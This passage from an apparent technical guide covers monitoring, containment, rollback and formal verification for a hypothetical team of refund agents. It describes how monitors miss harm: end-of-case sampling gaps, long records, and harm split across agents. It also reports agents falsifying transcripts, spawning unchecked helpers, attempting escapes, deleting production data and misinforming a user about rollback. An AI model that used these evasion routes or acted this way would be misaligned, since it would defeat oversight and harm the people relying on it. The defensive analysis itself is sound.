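| Step | How to measure it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The system records the action | Compare the agents' logs with the payment service's own list | 99% |
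| The record is accurate | Compare the amounts, times and recipients in both | 99% |
| A person or program examines it | Count how many planted cases reach an examiner | 95% |
| The examiner recognises the harm | Count how many of those cases the examiner flags | 83% |
| The response comes in time | Time the response to each flagged case | 90% |

If the company examines 95% of harmful actions and recognises 83% of those, it catches 0.95 × 0.83, or about 79%. Including the other three steps lowers the coverage to about 70%. If the agents would otherwise make 20 wrongful refunds a day, the monitoring would stop 14 and leave 6, which is within Claim A's limit of ten.

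The multiplication is valid only if each value is a share of the *harmful* actions that got through the previous step. A company could examine 95% of all actions and still miss most of the harm if the unexamined 5% came from an account with unusually broad permissions.

Planted cases are harmful actions that the company stages, so it knows the right answer. For example, a tester could have a helper approve a refund for a parcel that clearly arrived, with the money going to an account the company controls. Reid and colleagues recommend slipping such cases into the reviewers' normal work, then comparing how many they catch with how many people catch when they have plenty of time. With about 220 varied cases, the company could measure a recognition rate near 83% to within five percentage points.

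### Gaps in the record

An incident at Anthropic shows what happens when the first step fails. According to rud.is (2026), an agent following outdated instructions started helpers with their permission checks switched off, and the monitoring didn't cover those helpers. Staff found out when one of the helpers deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes it was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

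The refund company can look for gaps in its monitoring by comparing records from two different systems. If the payment service lists 8,000 payments and the agents' logs account for 7,920, the logs cover 99% of payments. Staff should look into the other 80 first, since an agent outside the monitoring could have made them. The comparison also shows whether the logs are accurate. Agents have falsified their own transcripts, so the gateway, rather than the agents, should write the main record.

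Even a complete and accurate log can fail to reveal an attack. Anthropic warns that when a planted instruction gets an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. The company deploying the agent therefore also has to record what the agent read beforehand, and ideally scan that material for planted instructions before the agent sees it.

### How much a sample covers

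Examining everything can be expensive, so companies often examine a sample. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic described how it monitored its staff's use of agents. One monitor, a Claude model, checked 25% of the steps in which agents on the most common internal software took an action, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic that involved tools. Another monitor checked only the text that agents wrote, including their reasoning, but it checked all of that text for the most common software.

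Sampling 25% of steps usually lets the monitor see more than 25% of the actions, because each step usually comes with the conversation that led up to it. A monitor that reads step 15 can also see step 3. The refund team takes about 20 actions per request, so a harmful first action has a 99.7% chance of being visible in at least one sampled step (1 − 0.75²⁰). If the harmful action is the eighteenth, it is visible only in the last three steps, and the chance drops to 58% (1 − 0.75³).

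Random sampling is therefore weakest at the end of a case, when the team pays the customer and sends the reply. The company should examine every payment and outgoing message, and use sampling only for routine steps such as delivery checks.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Before July's incidents, it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

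### People who approve every action

Requiring a person to approve each action may not ensure that someone examines it first. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

A planted-case experiment is much better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through, changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

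The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether to allow each action. But the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and the gap between its result and the testers' is too large to be explained by inattentive testers alone.

The results also suggest that adding human review to the classifier would catch few additional dangerous commands. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those (about 5%). Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers seem to have been worst at spotting the commands that the classifier missed.

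Users are more critical of larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, though probably often for reasons other than safety. The refund company would likely get more useful review from its staff by asking them to approve changes to the refund rules instead of thousands of payments a day.

### What an automatic classifier misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the classifier works. Some actions that rarely do harm, such as reading files or editing them within the project, skip it. For the rest, a quick first stage answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions and clears most of them.

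| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | Misses on 1,000 invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 83% in the coverage calculation is 100% minus the 17% miss rate. That miss rate is based on only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to about 30%.

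In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated that as permission to overwrite the project's history. A refund classifier could make the same mistake if the lead told a helper to "resolve this today" and the helper took that as permission to pay.

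Anthropic has since improved the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with invented cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting.

An outside stress test had a far worse result. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios, built from four tasks, in which auto mode failed to stop 115 of 142 overreaching actions, a miss rate of 81%. The published counts imply that 51 of the 142 never reached the classifier, because they were types of action that skip it. The classifier stopped 27 of the other 91. In the coverage calculation, auto mode examined 64% of the overreaching actions and recognised 30% of those, so it caught 19% overall.

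The scenarios were artificial and came from very few tasks, so 81% is a poor estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. But the test does show how much a recognition rate depends on the cases tested. If the refund company's classifier recognised 30% of harmful actions instead of 83%, total coverage would fall from 70% to 25%. The team would then make 15 wrongful refunds a day and break Claim A. The company therefore has to measure the recognition rate on its own refunds and can't rely on a vendor's figure.

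Harmful behavior is also harder to recognize in long records. On a set of difficult test records, Anthropic's monitor flagged 87% of the harmful ones. It flagged 63% when 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless text were added before each record, and 32% when another 200,000 were also added after it. The test used only 20 records, and Anthropic notes that adding text on both sides is less like its real setup, where the monitor runs many times along each transcript. Some deliberate attacks got past the monitor almost every time, so the share of ordinary mistakes it catches is a poor guide to how well it would catch an agent or attacker who knows its weaknesses.

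### The cost of false alarms

At 200,000 actions a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% produces 800 false alerts. If each takes five minutes to review, that is about 67 hours of work a day, enough for eight or nine people. Using only the cautious first stage would cut misses by at least half, but it would produce 17,000 false alerts a day and need about 177 reviewers.

Hardly any of the alerts would be real. If the team makes ten wrongful refunds a day and the classifier catches 83% of them, reviewers see about eight real problems among 808 alerts. A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time. Something similar has happened at Anthropic, where human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments.

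Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload per reviewer and tracking how long alerts wait, how long reviewers spend on each, and how many planted errors they catch. If the workload exceeds the maximum, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers.

The company can also reduce the number of alerts, but each way of doing so has a cost:

- **Check fewer actions.** If only 3 of the 20 actions on each request can move money or information, and the false-alarm rate stays the same, checking just those produces 120 false alerts a day, or ten hours of review. The classifier will then miss any harm that starts with an action it doesn't check.
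- **Let the agent deal with the block.** In auto mode, Claude usually either finds a safer way to do the job or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. This suits coding, where there is often another way. A refund helper may have only one way to pay, and if false alarms were independent, about 7.7% of requests would have at least one (1 − 0.996²⁰). Many of those customers would have to wait.
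- **Filter the alerts again.** A further filter in Anthropic's internal monitoring removed 95% of one monitor's flags, and researchers reviewed about 50 cases by hand each week. When Anthropic planted five harmful transcripts in a day's traffic, four got through to the researchers. With so few cases, it could be 95% confident only that the true rate was above 34%. The monitor also flagged two real incidents in which a model accidentally deleted many computing jobs, but neither reached the researchers.

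A small number of alerts is hard to interpret without planted cases. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and got about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from its own red-teaming, and none of the highest severity. The monitor had flagged everything that employees separately reported. That is encouraging, but the comparison can't reveal harm that both the monitor and the employees missed.

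### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

Whether a response is in time depends on the harm. If the payment service holds each refund for an hour before sending the money, a reviewer who cancels a wrongful refund within 50 minutes prevents the loss. But finding a data leak even a minute after the message has been sent is too late to protect that customer. For Claim B, the company should therefore count only the leaks it blocks, even if it later finds every one.

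A monitor only helps where it is switched on. Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during evaluations that ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public models. According to Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what the models did. Anthropic has since built a classifier for its evaluations that blocks an attempt to escape the test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

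Later review is still worth doing because a reviewer can read the whole case and see how it turned out, whereas a blocking classifier has to allow or stop an action quickly, before anyone can see what happens next. The company can also improve the classifier using the harmful actions that reviewers find.

### Harm that no single agent's record shows

The calculation so far assumes that each harmful action looks harmful on its own, but a group of agents can spread harm over steps that all look fine. For example, one refund helper opens a customer's record to check an address, another copies the address into a case note, and a third uses the note to answer a stranger's question. A monitor that checks each helper separately sees only a lookup, a note and a helpful reply. Anderson reports that Anthropic's monitoring failed this way in the GTG-1002 hacking incident, when the attackers deliberately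 split harmful tasks across a system of agents.

Delegation can also make it harder for a monitor to tell whether an agent is doing what the user asked. A helper gets its instructions from the lead, so a monitor watching only the helper will treat those instructions as the user's wishes. If the lead has misread the request, the helper's payment will look authorised. Anthropic's auto mode therefore checks the task when one agent delegates it, while the monitor can still compare it with the user's words. When the helper returns its work, auto mode checks the helper's whole history in case something it read has hijacked it, but this second check only adds a warning.

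Finally, people may be unable to follow what the agents are telling one another. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment from 2025 in which four agents were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another couldn't find the list and created an empty file with a suitable name, which the agents then treated as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Reid and colleagues think that a readable record of changes to the shared files would have shown that the empty file was odd, because it had no source. A label showing who had created the file, and on what evidence, would also have helped.

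### Tracing requests and watching the whole group

To fix this, the company needs to connect related records and look for patterns in the rest. It can't just give everything to one monitor, because if each action takes 200 tokens to describe, the refund team's record for one day is 40 million tokens long, and monitors already do poorly on records a hundredth of that length.

The system gives each request a number and attaches it to every message, lookup, note and payment that follows. It also records which running copy of the model acted, who assigned the task and the customer's original message. A monitor can then read one request from start to finish, across all the helpers, and compare the payment with the customer's message instead of the lead's summary of it. A fixed format for handoffs, with fields for the task, the sender and the reason, makes the trail easier for people to follow.

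Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct completed cases, then measuring how accurate they are, how long they take and which handoffs they miss. Even a perfect trace won't always identify a culprit, because some harm comes from a combination of actions that are each reasonable. The company can attribute that harm only to the group.

Tracing by request also misses harm that spans several requests, such as a trick that fraudsters use on many helpers. For that, the company needs measurements of the whole team:

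| Signal | What it might reveal | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid per purchase or address | Double payments, or one person using several accounts | A family shares an address |
| Number of helpers opening one customer's record | Data passing from helper to helper | A difficult case changed hands |
| Refunds for each stated reason | A trick that works on every helper | A courier lost a van full of parcels |
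| Share of payments the checker rejects | The checker approving almost everything | The helpers have improved |
| Traffic through a service the task doesn't need | A hidden message board | A software update |

Say the team normally pays 400 refunds a day for lost parcels. If those claims were independent, the daily total would typically vary by about 20 (the square root of 400), so 500 in one day would be a clear warning, even if each refund looked fine. Real traffic varies more than this, so the company should set the alarm level from its own history. A fraudster who filed ten false claims a day would stay within the normal variation and could collect up to $5,000 a day.

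### Whether to trust the models' written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. Reid and colleagues consider this written reasoning one of the best tools available for understanding an agent's decisions. The model uses the text to work through the problem, and for some tasks it must write out certain steps to succeed.

Anthropic's experiments support this view. A monitor that saw only the written reasoning flagged 96% of records from a test in which models secretly pursued a harmful second task. It still flagged 97% after Anthropic removed direct mentions of that task. It flagged only 72% of invented examples of harmful reasoning, partly because it sometimes missed harmful actions that the model had considered and then rejected.

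The main argument against relying on a model's written reasoning is that it may not match what the model is doing. Reid and colleagues accept that this happens. Mowshowitz worries about what happens if a model can tell when nobody is reading its reasoning, and about developers accidentally training models to hide their reasoning. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model could learn to write acceptable reasons without changing its behaviour.

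Developers try to avoid training on models' reasoning, but some have done it by accident. Anthropic found that this had happened in a fraction of its training runs, and OpenAI found similar errors affecting several models released before GPT-5.5. OpenAI's analysis showed no clear loss in how well monitors could read those models, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI expects that enough training pressure of this kind would make models harder to monitor.

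Anthropic's approval classifier ignores the agent's reasoning so that the agent's arguments can't lead it to a bad decision. Anthropic chose this design partly because the classifier did worse on overreaching actions when it could read the agent's messages and tool results. A monitor that reads the reasoning can still complement the classifier by catching an agent whose actions look harmless but whose stated plan doesn't.

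For the refund company, incriminating reasoning is much stronger evidence than innocent reasoning. Staff should investigate if a helper writes that it will approve a claim to meet its target. Writing that the customer deserves the money shows very little, because a helper that has misread a receipt will give the same explanation in good faith. The company can measure how much access to the reasoning helps by running its planted cases with and without it. It should repeat the comparison whenever the vendor updates the model, since the new version's training may have changed how much its reasoning reveals.

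## Showing that the system can be stopped and its actions undone

When monitoring catches a problem, the company has to be able to stop the agents on the refund team, restore their software and memory to an earlier state, and reverse what they did in the world. People often call all of this "rollback", but the company can easily have one of these abilities without the others.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's memory from the world it acts on. The company can always restore the memory to an earlier point, because it is data, but can reverse only some of the agent's effects on the world. If an agent pays a fraudster $400 and staff then restore its memory to a point before the payment, the fraudster still has the money and the agent no longer has any record of paying it.

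### Which actions the company can take back

An action is reversible if the company can fully undo it on its own. It is compensable if its effects last but a second action can largely make up for them, usually at some cost. It is irreversible if nothing can adequately make up for its effects.

| Action | Class | What the company can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Record a refund in the company's own ledger | Reversible | Cancel the entry |
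| Approve a payment that the payment service is still holding | Reversible | Cancel the payment |
| Refuse a valid refund | Compensable | Pay late and apologise |
| Pay a wrongful refund | Compensable at best | Ask for the money back |
| Disclose customer data to a stranger | Irreversible | Warn the customer |

An honest customer may return an overpayment, but a fraudster will probably have moved the money. Reid and colleagues point out that contract disputes and court cases also move far more slowly than agents do. The company should therefore count every paid refund as lost in its worst-case estimate.

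A system's design can change which class an action belongs to. If the payment service holds each refund for an hour, the refund is reversible for that hour. If the database moves deleted records to an archive, deletion becomes reversible too. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends that companies classify actions in advance and explicitly authorise any that they can't compensate for. This is better than leaving the decision to an agent halfway through a task.

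### Why a stop command may not stop the agents

Most companies build their agents on a ready-made framework that includes controls for pausing and cancelling. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks and found that actions could still take effect after the software had reported a cancellation or timeout. Some official documentation warns of this. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) quote the rules of A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, which say that an agent attempts to cancel "but success is not guaranteed".

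*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why a cancellation receipt, a revoked password and a closed program don't prove that an agent's work has stopped. For example, an agent might schedule a refund for midnight. Staff could then cancel its task, revoke its access and watch its program exit, but the payment service would still pay at midnight because it had already accepted the instruction and doesn't check the agent's access again.

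The service that carries out an action has to take part in stopping it. In Zhu and Wang's small test suite, a scheduled action still took effect in both runs that relied on cancellation alone, but in neither of the two runs where the receiving service also blocked anything that depended on authority that had been withdrawn.

For the refund team, a reasonable stopping sequence would be:

1. Revoke the team's credentials, and have the payment service and message gateway refuse its requests. The payment service should also hold any payment it has accepted but not sent. This comes first because it works even if the agents keep running.
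2. Freeze the queues so that no helper picks up a new request. Emptying them of harmful actions would not be enough. In Zhan and colleagues' workflow tests, agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable harmful actions when the alert came, and later work would have produced the rest.
3. End every agent, including any that other agents started. Reid and colleagues recommend that a lead pass the shutdown signal to its helpers, and that every agent have a time limit in case the signal never arrives.
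4. Hold messages in transit. If the lead has just assigned a request, that message may be the only record of who has it.
5. Ask the payment service what happened to every payment that was under way. As *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out, an error message doesn't prove that an action failed. The payment may have gone through and only the confirmation got lost.

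Zhu and Wang's method has three possible results: stopped, not stopped and unknown. An unknown result never changes to "stopped" just because time has passed. The refund company should adopt the same rule, since staff under pressure will be tempted to treat a lack of response as a successful stop.

Stopping the agents also doesn't remove the reason they misbehaved. Zhan and colleagues note that in the Hugging Face incident, newly started agents rebuilt the message board after OpenAI wiped it.

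### Stopping only part of the team

The company might prefer to stop one faulty helper and let the other 48 keep working. Zhan and colleagues tested this on teams of seven agents. Cancelling only the faulty agent prevented further harm in 12 of 42 runs. It failed in the other 30 because other agents had already read the faulty agent's output. Cancelling every agent prevented further harm in all 42 runs but saved none of the work at risk.

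The researchers' own system, Airlock, records what each agent reads. After an alert, it traces where the faulty output went and blocks the actions that output could have influenced. It prevented further harm in all 42 runs, and its more selective setting typically kept all the unaffected work.

These were favourable conditions, since the agents followed fixed scripts and the alert always identified the right source. With 63 agents, only 1 of 22 runs avoided further harm, because the records of who had read what arrived too late. The refund team, with 50 agents, is closer to that size. It can also tolerate a complete stop, because an hour's pause delays only about 417 refunds.

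A partial stop can also leave the agents with conflicting records. Suppose staff pause the lead but leave the helpers running, and a helper's report of a $300 payment gets lost during the pause. When the lead restarts, it may assign the request again, causing a double payment, which is one of the hazards on the company's list.

Restoring backups made at different times can cause the same problem, even if no one has paused an agent. Suppose the lead's backup was made just before the lead assigned a request, and the helper's just after the helper paid it. Once both are restored, the lead's records list the request as unassigned, although the team has already paid it.

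The computer scientists K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published a solution in 1985. One process saves its state and then sends a marker to every process it can message, before sending anything else. Any process that receives a marker for the first time saves its own state and sends markers in the same way. It also saves any messages from each other process that arrive before that process's marker, because those messages were in transit.

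This works if messages arrive in order and none are lost. In the backup example, if the lead saves its state before assigning the request, its marker reaches the helper before the assignment does. The helper then saves its state before it has the request, and the two backups agree. The harness, not the language model, would save the states and send the markers. The refund company could avoid much of this complexity by keeping the status of every request in one database instead of in the agents' memories.

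Even a consistent snapshot doesn't include the outside world. If the company restores the 2:00 snapshot at 3:00, the agents have no record of the payments they made in between and may make them again. When Zhan and colleagues returned LangGraph, a popular framework, to an earlier checkpoint and let it continue, it repeated 25 outside actions.

Banks often catch repeated payments by their reference number, but *ACRFence* (2026) describes how this check can fail when a system is restored after a crash. The language model may write a different reference for the same payment, so the bank accepts it as a new one. A dishonest payee could cause the crash on purpose. The refund company's payment service should therefore generate the reference from the case number and never let an agent write it.

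### Sagas and undo systems for agents

Within one database, software can group several changes so that all of them take effect or none do. This is impractical for a job that runs for hours across several companies' systems. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative called a saga. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga splits the job into small transactions and pairs each with a compensating transaction that undoes its effects. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating transactions for the completed steps, normally in reverse order.

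| Step in a refund | Compensating step |
|---|---|
| Reserve $200 in the ledger | Release the reservation |
| Pay the customer $200 | Ask for the money back |
| Record the returned item as stock | Remove the item from stock |
| Email the customer | None |

If the third step fails because the item never arrived, the company has to try to recover $200 from the customer. It would do better to check the item in before paying. In general, the steps that are hardest to undo should come last.

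Undoing one agent's work can also disrupt another's. For example, if one agent wrongly gives a customer $200 in store credit, the customer might spend it on an order that a second agent approves. Cancelling the credit would then leave that order unpaid, so the company would have to deal with both the credit and the order.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to work out the details of each compensating step. A model that misread the original receipt could also get the repayment wrong. The refund company should use ordinary software to work out these details, and save the amount and recipient when it makes the payment.

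Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine compensation with holding back. Their system lets agents take reversible actions immediately but holds irreversible ones, such as emails, until the whole job is ready to complete. They tested it on 500 jobs that should have ended without sending an email:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email in the wrong class | 300 |
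| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

Two older methods also sent none once the researchers set them up to hold emails, so holding emails seems to matter more than which system does it. The 300 emails show how much depends on the classification, so the refund company's list should be checked by someone who didn't write it.

Mohammadi and colleagues also used simulated customer-service tasks for an online shop and made 30% of the agent's tool calls fail. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leftover or duplicate effects. Restoring a checkpoint and retrying completed 16, and the other methods completed at most two. The failure rate was deliberately extreme, but the best method still failed on 13 tasks, so a company shouldn't rely on undoing actions to make up for weak prevention.

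*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### How much money can leave before the team stops

The refund team handles about 6.94 requests a minute. If staff need 30 minutes to detect a fault and 5 minutes to stop the team, it handles about 243 requests in the meantime. At $500 each, the most it can lose is

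243 × $500 = $121,500

Most of this loss would occur before the fault is detected. Halving the time to detect it would save about $52,000, while halving the time to stop would save less than $9,000. The real loss would usually be much smaller, since most faults don't turn every request into a maximum payment. But it could also be larger, because the limit doubles at twice the average traffic, and the fault could go undetected for more than 30 minutes if monitoring misses it.

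The company can reduce its maximum loss by capping spending or delaying payment. Suppose the team normally pays out $20,000 in refunds an hour. The payment service could stop paying once the total for the last 60 minutes reaches $30,000, or it could hold every refund for an hour and cancel the held ones when staff stop the team. The table shows the maximum loss at average traffic.

| Protection | Detected in 30 minutes | Detected in 3 hours |
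|---|---|---|
| None | $121,500 | $642,000 |
| Hourly cap of $30,000 | $30,000 | $107,000 |
| One-hour delay | $0 | $434,000 |
| Both | $0 | $77,000 |

The delay prevents the whole loss if staff act within the hour, but helps much less if they take longer. The cap limits losses even when nobody has noticed a problem, but it can block honest refunds on a busy day and won't stop a fraudster who takes $5,000 a day. Using both seems clearly worthwhile, because customers are used to waiting days for a refund.

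Neither protects customer data. The company could also hold emails for an hour, but a customer in a live chat won't wait that long, so the claim about data leaks (Claim B) still depends on containment.

### Deletions in production

During a freeze on changes in July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database that the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work, and that he then recovered the data manually. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin says the rollback did work. According to The Stack, Replit's guide already described a rollback that covered database changes.

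The data could be restored, but the person who needed to restore it relied on the agent for information about how to do so. Staff at the refund company should know from their own tests what they can restore, so that they never have to ask an agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced better rollback, a mode in which the agent only plans, and automatic separation of development databases from production ones. The separation is probably the most valuable change, since it would have kept the agent away from the live data.

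Later deletions were faster or did more damage. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds, too fast for a five-minute stopping procedure to have helped. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) says that the agent had access to the production server and erased months of work, which suggests that nobody had a usable copy.

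These are news reports about single agents, and none is a full technical investigation. METR's account of the OpenAI incident is much more thorough, but it concerns a test. The cases are still enough to show that a company needs backups its agents can't delete, and that it has to try restoring data from them before an emergency.

### The evidence to demand

A reviewer should ask for timed drills at full load. In a copy of the system with all 50 agents and at least seven requests a minute, testers plant a fault without warning the staff on duty. They measure the time to detection, and then the time until the last payment or message leaves. The times should come from the payment service and the gateway, because agents may keep acting after their own software reports a stop.

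Some drills should include a second failure, such as a lead agent that has crashed and can't pass on the shutdown signal, or a payment service that responds slowly. Some should happen at night, when the person on duty needs the authority to stop the agents without asking a manager. Twenty drills that all finish within five minutes would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 14% of stops take longer. The company should report how long each drill took, not just the average.

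The evidence should also include restoration tests. Staff should rebuild the system from a backup on separate machines, record how long it takes, and compare the result with the payment service's list. They should also crash the agents partway through a batch of test payments, restore them, let them continue, and count the missing and duplicate payments. Finally, they should try to delete the backups with the agents' credentials and confirm that the attempt fails.

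Finally, the case needs a list of irreversible actions, each with an extra safeguard and a named person who authorised it. For the refund team, the list might begin like this:

| Action | Extra safeguard |
|---|---|
| Send a reply that contains customer data | Only the current customer's record, sent only to the address on file |
| Pay a refund (treated as irreversible) | One-hour delay, hourly cap and a reference based on the case number |
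| Permanently delete a customer's record | No agent has permission; staff archive the record first |
| Delete or change a log | No agent has permission; the log accepts only new entries |

The reviewer can check the list against everything the agents' credentials allow them to do. If an agent can take an irreversible action that isn't on the list, the company should remove that permission before launch.

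## What can be proved about a group of agents

A mathematical proof can cover every situation, including commands that no tester would think of, while drills and tests cover only the situations that somebody tried. Proof is therefore attractive for Claim B (at most one leak of customer data a year on average), which the refund company can't establish by testing. But a proof applies to a description of the system, and the description may be wrong or omit something important. The company can prove useful facts about the software around its agents, somewhat less about the group, and very little about whether the agents decide well.

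### The parts of a formal guarantee

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a modelled system meets a specification under stated assumptions. Suppose the payment service keeps a running total of what the team has paid on each request, so that two helpers can't each pay $400 on the same request.

- **Model:** When an agent asks to pay an amount a, the service checks whether t + a ≤ 500. If so, it pays and adds a to t. Otherwise it refuses, and t stays the same.
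- **Specification:** The total t never exceeds 500.
- **Assumptions:** The service handles one payment at a time, and the agents have no other way to pay.
- **Proof:** The total starts at 0, which is within the limit. If it is within the limit before a command, it is still within the limit afterwards, because the service either checks the new total or changes nothing. The limit therefore holds after any number of commands.

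This proof doesn't depend on the agents, so the limit would hold even if they were careless, hostile or far more capable than today's models. Engineers usually write longer proofs in a language such as Lean, Isabelle or Dafny, so that a computer can check them and nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote them.

The company can still lose money. Two payments at the same instant would break one of the assumptions, and a customer could file one purchase under two case numbers, which the specification allows because its limits apply to requests, not purchases. Moon and Varshney (2026) identify the same two gaps in their own work, *Containment Verification*: an action can bypass the verified software, or the policy can fail to capture what its author wanted.

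### Verified software around the agents

The best-known verified isolation software is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009, after roughly 20 person-years of work, its developers proved that about 8,700 lines of its code do what their specification requires, assuming that the hardware works. A company could run its agents' sandboxes on a kernel like this to prevent agents from escaping by exploiting bugs in the verified code. It would not protect against a badly chosen permission, because the kernel would enforce that permission as written.

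Moon and Varshney apply the same idea to the harness. They verified the core of PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. Their proof assumes that the language model may select any action from a fixed list at any time. Whatever it selects, the harness opens files only inside one folder, calls only approved tools, and stops after a set number of steps.

A guarantee like this doesn't weaken as models improve, which is a major advantage over red-teaming. But it requires every outside effect to pass through the list of actions, and the list has to be narrow. If one of the actions is "run any command", almost nothing can be proved. The refund team is a good candidate because its helpers need only about six functions, such as looking up a customer and paying a refund.

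### One information-flow rule for the refund team

A helper has to read a customer's record and also send replies, so the company can't forbid either. It needs a rule about which data may go into which reply. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and keeps them attached as software copies, combines and summarises the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft system with two kinds of label. A confidentiality label records who may see the data, and an integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source.

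For the refund team, the confidentiality rule could be that anything made from two pieces of data, x and y, may go only to people who may see both:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The gateway then sends a message m to a person r only if r ∈ readers(m).

Suppose a helper answers Ana using her record, which Ana and the staff may see, and a case note about Ben, which Ben and the staff may see. The reply's label is {Ana, staff} ∩ {Ben, staff} = {staff}, so the gateway blocks the reply from being sent to Ana. This decision doesn't depend on whether the text looks suspicious or an attacker was involved.

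A language model mixes together everything it has read. Once the helper has seen Ben's note, the company has to assume that anything the helper writes might contain Ben's data. The helper then can't send Ana any reply, even one that just confirms her parcel has arrived. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls it an open challenge to choose which parts of a model's context to label separately. The refund company can mostly avoid this problem by starting each request in a clean sandbox that holds only one customer's data.

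Integrity is harder because every refund depends on what the customer wrote, so a rule that no payment may depend on untrusted text would block them all. The company has to let some untrusted information through on purpose. For example, a model without tools could read the email and choose one of five fixed reasons for the refund. A dishonest customer could still get a false reason accepted, but couldn't pass an instruction to the agent that pays. Fides restricts answers to fixed formats in a similar way.

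### CaMeL and its successors

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues used these ideas in a 2025 design called CaMeL. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call. An instruction hidden in an email can change a value in the program, but it can't add a step. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on the program before it runs, and supports requirements that something eventually happens. For example, the refund team could be required to answer every customer, so a team that stayed safe by doing nothing would fail.

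CaMeL came without a proof that its tracking catches every leak, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two gaps. The first is that CaMeL labels a variable as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it. If that step doesn't run, the variable keeps its old label, even though its unchanged value gives the secret away. The second is that CaMeL retries failed programs, and each attempt reveals whether the policy blocked it, which is one yes-or-no answer about the data. An attacker who could force enough retries could work out a nine-digit account number from about 30 answers, since 2³⁰ is just over a billion.

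Garby and colleagues wrote a small programming language for agents and proved that every program in it satisfies a form of noninterference. For secrets, this means changing the secret data doesn't change what an outsider can see, apart from whether the program finishes. A computer checked the proof, which covers the same program that calls the language model. The guarantee depends on people labelling the data sources correctly.

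Full noninterference would be too strict for the refund team, because Ana's reply is supposed to depend on her record. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes comparing the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and safeguards but never obeys an injected instruction. The real agent is secure if it leaks nothing that the imaginary one wouldn't.

Dongol proves that an agent meets this standard if, as soon as it reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool an injection could use. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers only one tool call. An agent that only reads emails could work this way, but one that has to reply to them couldn't. Dongol's results also don't cover groups of agents, or agents that choose each step as they go.

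One of Dongol's examples is useful even without the theorem. If a person approves "one message", an injected instruction can make the agent use that approval for a different message. Approving the exact message prevents this. Refund staff should likewise approve "$200 on case 81" rather than "the next payment".

### How much work the agents still get done

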